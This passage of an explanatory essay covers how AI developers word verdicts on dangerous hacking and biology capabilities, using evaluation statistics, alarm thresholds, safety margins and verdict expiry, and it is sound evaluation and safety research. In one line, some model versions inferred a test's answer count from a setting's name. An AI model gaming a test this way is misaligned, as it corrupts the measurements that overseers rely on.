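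Some of the work also depended on visual and hands-on skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group may not have used the models well, since 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

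The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But the trial may understate the danger in other ways, because the participants were novices, the models are now more than a year old, and an attacker might have longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

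The result also may not carry over to hacking. In the laboratory, a person had to carry out every instruction by hand, and a failed attempt could waste days. A hacking model can run its own commands, check at once whether they worked, and try again for a few dollars. Skill on a test is therefore more likely to help an attacker with hacking than with laboratory work.

A similar trial in hacking could supply the cost figures missing from DeepMind's framework. People of a stated skill level would attempt a complete attack on a cyber range, randomly assigned to work with or without a model. Researchers would record the hours and money spent at each stage, note where anyone got stuck, and supply the missing step. If people got stuck at the same stage with and without the model, that stage would still be the bottleneck for attackers of that skill level.

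## Word the verdict, with a margin and an expiry date

Developers rarely have a randomised trial when a model is ready for release, so they must choose safeguards using the test results they have, which often include failures on the hardest tasks. OpenAI has published its reasoning for a series of models, and in under ten months its verdicts on hacking went from "does not reach High" to Critical.

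### Below High in November 2025

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. The model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The threshold for Critical is much higher, since the model has to break into hardened systems without human guidance.

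According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), past attacks that caused severe harm by either of the High routes all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI chose three tests to match:

- **Professional-level CTFs** test whether the model can find and exploit flaws. The model gets many runs at each task.
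- **Cyber range scenarios** test whole attacks. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 runs.
- **CVE-Bench** tests consistency on known flaws in real web applications. It counts the average success of single attempts, because an attacker who often makes mistakes is easier to detect.

OpenAI considered strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of the thresholds on the CTFs and CVE-Bench. It passed six of the eight range scenarios, solved one partly through an unintended misconfiguration, and failed the one that combined an unstable connection with gaining higher privileges. In Irregular's tests, it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. Irregular concluded that these results did not suggest the model could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI's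 internal Safety Advisory Group then recommended against a High rating.

OpenAI's "does not reach High" is a stronger claim than Irregular's "do not suggest", because it describes the model rather than the evidence. Six failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 39% on similar challenges, so Irregular's hard challenges alone could support only the weaker wording.

Another weakness of Irregular's tests was that they did not make full use of compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its working memory. Irregular rated the model about the same as GPT-5 or slightly worse. Yet OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI credited much of the improvement to compaction. The advisory group recommended harder tests and more effort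 to draw out models' full ability when outsiders test them.

The CTF rise also shows how quickly a margin can disappear. It multiplied the odds of success by about 8.6, which is 2.1 units on the item response scale. If the invented model in the four-rung example improved that much, its chance of solving each top task would rise from under 2% to 14%, and its chance of solving at least one of the ten would be 77%.

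### Treated as High in February 2026

Eleven weeks after the verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule High out after the model passed all three "canary thresholds" (scores that serve as an alarm).

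GPT-5.3-Codex still had a ceiling failure. It failed 3 of 15 range scenarios, including one on evading security monitoring and one on intercepting network traffic. It also solved nothing on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. OpenAI gave more weight to the 12 scenarios the model passed, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

Chance may have decided the result on one of the three thresholds. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. Two equally reliable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. If the threshold lay between the two scores, a rerun could have put either model on the other side of it.

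Requiring a model to pass every alarm also makes a missed danger more likely. If a dangerous model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of three alarms, there would be a 27% chance that it failed at least one. OpenAI defends the rule on the grounds that severe attacks have required all three skills. But a skilled person could supply the missing skill for a model that finds flaws well but works inconsistently, and that model would stay below High under this rule. A developer worried about this could treat any one alarm as enough, but would get more false alarms.

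### From High to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but below Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had the model search for flaws in widely used, hardened software for days at a time, with a large computing budget. Sol never produced a complete exploit for a critical flaw in a standard configuration. It also failed all nine Elite challenges that Irregular gave it.

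OpenAI extended this verdict to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they scored lower than Sol on simpler tests. This shortcut is reasonable if all three models gain skills in roughly the same order, which is more likely for models from one family than for unrelated ones.

The card also described how close Sol had come. GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash a program through a memory flaw, but Sol used the same flaw to gain some control over it. Sol's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue and how to turn crashes into working attacks. Readers who saw only the word "below" would not have known that Sol could already do much of the work.

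Four weeks later, OpenAI issued its August notice about Astra, having concluded only the night before that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the verdict to say that Astra "meets" the threshold.

OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November. By then it had retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because recent models solved nearly everything on them. The CTF set was fairly new. OpenAI had built it from 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, but about five months after that model's release, Sol scored 96.7% on it. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list hacking tests for Critical, but none for High.

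| Date | Model | Failures on hard tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0 of 6 hard challenges solved | Does not reach High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 of 15 range scenarios failed | Treated as High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 9 Elite challenges solved | High, below Critical |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 7 Elite challenges solved | Meets Critical |

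Every model in the table failed the hardest tests Irregular gave it, yet the four verdicts range from below High to Critical. The verdicts depended instead on how much each model could do on tasks just below the hardest and, in Astra's case, on what it did to real hardened software.

### Biology, where the threshold itself is uncertain

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

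The hacking record supports that doubt, because OpenAI could not have predicted what Astra would do from any verdict on Sol. Tests run after training and before release can still detect a jump in skill, as they did with Astra. They give less protection if the developer has already used the model widely inside the company, or if they don't measure the skill that jumped.

To test for the Critical level, which in biology concerns experts working on novel pathogens, OpenAI asks models to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 40% of the variation in the results, up from 30% for Sol. OpenAI says it is difficult to set a threshold for this task, and it chose 60% after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It reasons that designing something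 new would be harder than this prediction task, so a low score may indicate limited dangerous skill. The test is therefore meant to be one that a model must be able to pass if it has the dangerous skill, which is the right kind of test for ruling the skill out.

A second test measures how well a model predicts whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. A simple baseline program scores 0.288, and the threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, which is 77% of the way from the baseline to the threshold, but it made no progress over the older model, Sol, which scored 0.529. Nobody knows whether a score of 0.600 would correspond to real danger, so it is unclear how far Astra is from being dangerous.

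A low score can also come from a bad test. OpenAI used to ask models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and set the threshold at 30%. Only one of the five was ever correct, so a model that picked one at random would score 20% on average. Sol scored 7.6%, and the generally stronger Astra scored zero. Scores that low suggest that the format misled the models, which did not know how many candidates would bind. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting how many were correct.

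### Acting before there is proof

A developer can wait to strengthen safeguards until tests prove that a model is dangerous, or strengthen them whenever tests fail to rule out danger. The choice matters most for models with mixed results, such as GPT-5.3-Codex.

The case for acting early is that proof takes time. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and it had to run Astra on difficult hacking tasks throughout. If it had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have run those tasks with weaker protection. The Hugging Face incident had already shown what could go wrong during such tests.

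The case for waiting is that false alarms hurt people doing legitimate work. OpenAI said that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they could get in the way of harmless users. It warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some not directly related to security. Defenders may lose the most. OpenAI's testing suggested that the GPT-5.6 models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, which gave defenders a temporary advantage. Defenders lose some of that time when restrictions slow them down. OpenAI tries to reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders wider access.

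The costs on each side imply a cut-off. Safeguards are worth having if:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of a false alarm ÷ harm the safeguards would prevent

Suppose safeguards would cost $50 million in blocked and delayed work, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. They are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, 21% of those that failed the hardest task were dangerous, compared with 3% of those that failed an easy but necessary one. The developer should therefore add safeguards if the model failed the hardest task, but could reasonably do without them if it failed the easy one.

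Another objection to the "cannot rule out" standard is that no number of failures proves that a model's success rate is zero. Without a stated cut-off, a developer could say of every model that it can't rule out danger, or stop saying so whenever that became inconvenient. Before the results come in, the developer should therefore publish the highest chance of success it is willing to accept.

### Setting the alarm below the danger level

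A safety margin is the gap between what a model might be able to do now and the level at which it would be dangerous. Alarm tasks fall inside that gap. They are easier than the dangerous task, so a model should start to solve them before it becomes dangerous.

The invented model solved nine, five, one and none of the ten tasks on each successive rung. Its developer might decide that a 10% chance of success on each top-rung task would be dangerous, because an attacker with ten independent attempts at a task would then have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A model at that level would have an ability of 1.8 on the item response scale and would solve 45% of the third-rung tasks, which take a person about 7.4 hours. The table compares three possible alarms.

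| The alarm goes off if the model solves | Chance of missing a model at the danger level | Chance of a false alarm for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten top tasks | 35% | 16% |
| At least three of the ten third-rung tasks | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of the ten third-rung tasks | 2% | 32% |

An alarm that goes off at the first success on the top rung, where the tasks are hardest, misses more dangers and raises more false alarms than one that requires three successes on the third rung. It is therefore a poor alarm, at least when the Rasch model fits the ladder. A developer who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm should require two successes on the third rung rather than three.

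### How long a verdict lasts

A model's performance can improve after testing even if its weights stay the same, because users write better scaffolds and spend more on each attempt. The developer may also train the model further. And people tend to apply an old verdict to the next model. A verdict should therefore expire after a set time, or earlier if the model or the way people use it changes.

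The margin gives a rough expiry date for the verdict. The invented model's estimated ability is −0.04, with a standard error of 0.46, so we can be 95% confident that it is below about 0.72. The danger level is 1.8, which leaves a margin of about 1.1 units, equivalent to a threefold increase in the length of task the model can handle. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for mostly software tasks, the margin would last about five and a half months. At the pace OpenAI's CTF scores rose in late 2025, it would last six or seven weeks.

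If the verdict expires after three months, progress on the slower trend would use up about half the margin by then, but a jump like the one in the CTF scores would exceed it. The developer therefore also needs to retest after any large gain, whatever the date. In December 2025, OpenAI adopted a simple version of this policy by planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. However, a rule that covers only new models would not trigger a retest when an old model gets a better scaffold.

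### Three verdicts on one model

A developer can write the verdict in six steps:

1. Before the test, name the attack, the attacker and the success rate that would be dangerous.
2. Report the results on every rung, with the number of attempts, the token budget and the set-up.
3. Calculate the highest success rate that the results leave open, and say what the calculation assumes.
4. Compare that rate with the danger level and state the margin.
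5. Set an expiry date and list the changes that would end the verdict sooner.
6. State the decision and the safeguards that follow from it.

Suppose the invented model had its safeguards off and a budget of 50 million tokens for its single attempt at each task. One possible verdict is too strong:

> The model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

Ten failures don't justify the word "cannot", and the tasks don't cover every serious attack. The sentence also ignores attackers who share the work with the model or choose weak targets.

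Another verdict is too weak:

> The tests do not prove that the model is safe, and it may have dangerous capabilities.

This is true of every model anyone has tested. It leaves out the evidence that this model is well short of the top tasks, and a reader can't tell from it what the developer should do.

A useful verdict is longer:

> With its safeguards off and 50 million tokens per attempt, the model tried ten hacking tasks once each and solved none. Each would take a skilled person about 55 hours. These failures alone are consistent with an average success rate of up to 26% on similar tasks. Adding the results from 30 easier tasks lowers that upper limit to about 4%, if all 40 tasks test the same skill. We judge that the model, working alone, is below our danger level of 10%, and that it would have to handle tasks about three times as long as it can now to reach that level. The model solved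 half of the one-hour tasks and may already help a person carry out an attack, so we are keeping our misuse monitoring. This verdict expires in three months, or sooner if we train the model further, anyone finds a clearly better scaffold, or the model solves three of the ten 7.4-hour tasks.

The 26% and 4% figures come from different assumptions, and the verdict should give both. A reader who doubts that the four rungs test one skill should use 26%, which is above the danger level, and conclude that the developer hasn't ruled the danger out. Correlated results matter less, because if they halved the information in the test, the 4% figure would rise only to about 5%.

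A verdict can also be short if it describes the target precisely. AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access to the network and someone had directed it to attack. It added that its test networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. In the same round of tests, Sol finished one range, The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished another, Doing Life, but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. A verdict that reported only the zero completions would have left out that progress.

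| Finding | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| No success on the hardest tasks, after few attempts or with a tight budget | "The model did not solve these tasks in this many attempts at this budget." |
| No success, but the upper bound is above the danger level | "We cannot rule out the skill." |
| The upper bound is below the danger level with a margin to spare, and more tokens no longer help | "We judge this version to be below the danger level for this attack until this date." |
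| The model fails an easy task that the attack requires, over many varied versions | "The model is unlikely to be able to carry out this attack alone." |
| No complete attack, but several attempts stop near the end | "The model did not finish alone, and a little help might be enough." |
| No attempt reached the stage that tests the skill | "We have not tested this skill." |
| The model passes the alarm tasks but not the hardest ones | "We are treating the model as dangerous while we test further." |
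| The easier tasks it solves save attackers time or money | "The model may increase harm even though it cannot complete the hardest attacks." |
| One confirmed success on a hardest task | "The model can do this at least sometimes." |
| Repeated success against hardened real systems without expert help | "The model has the skill." |

When several rows apply to the same model, the report should include the wording from each. For GPT-6 Astra, "did not solve these seven challenges" and "has the skill" were both accurate. AISI's later results on Zero Energy fitted the last row much better than the first.
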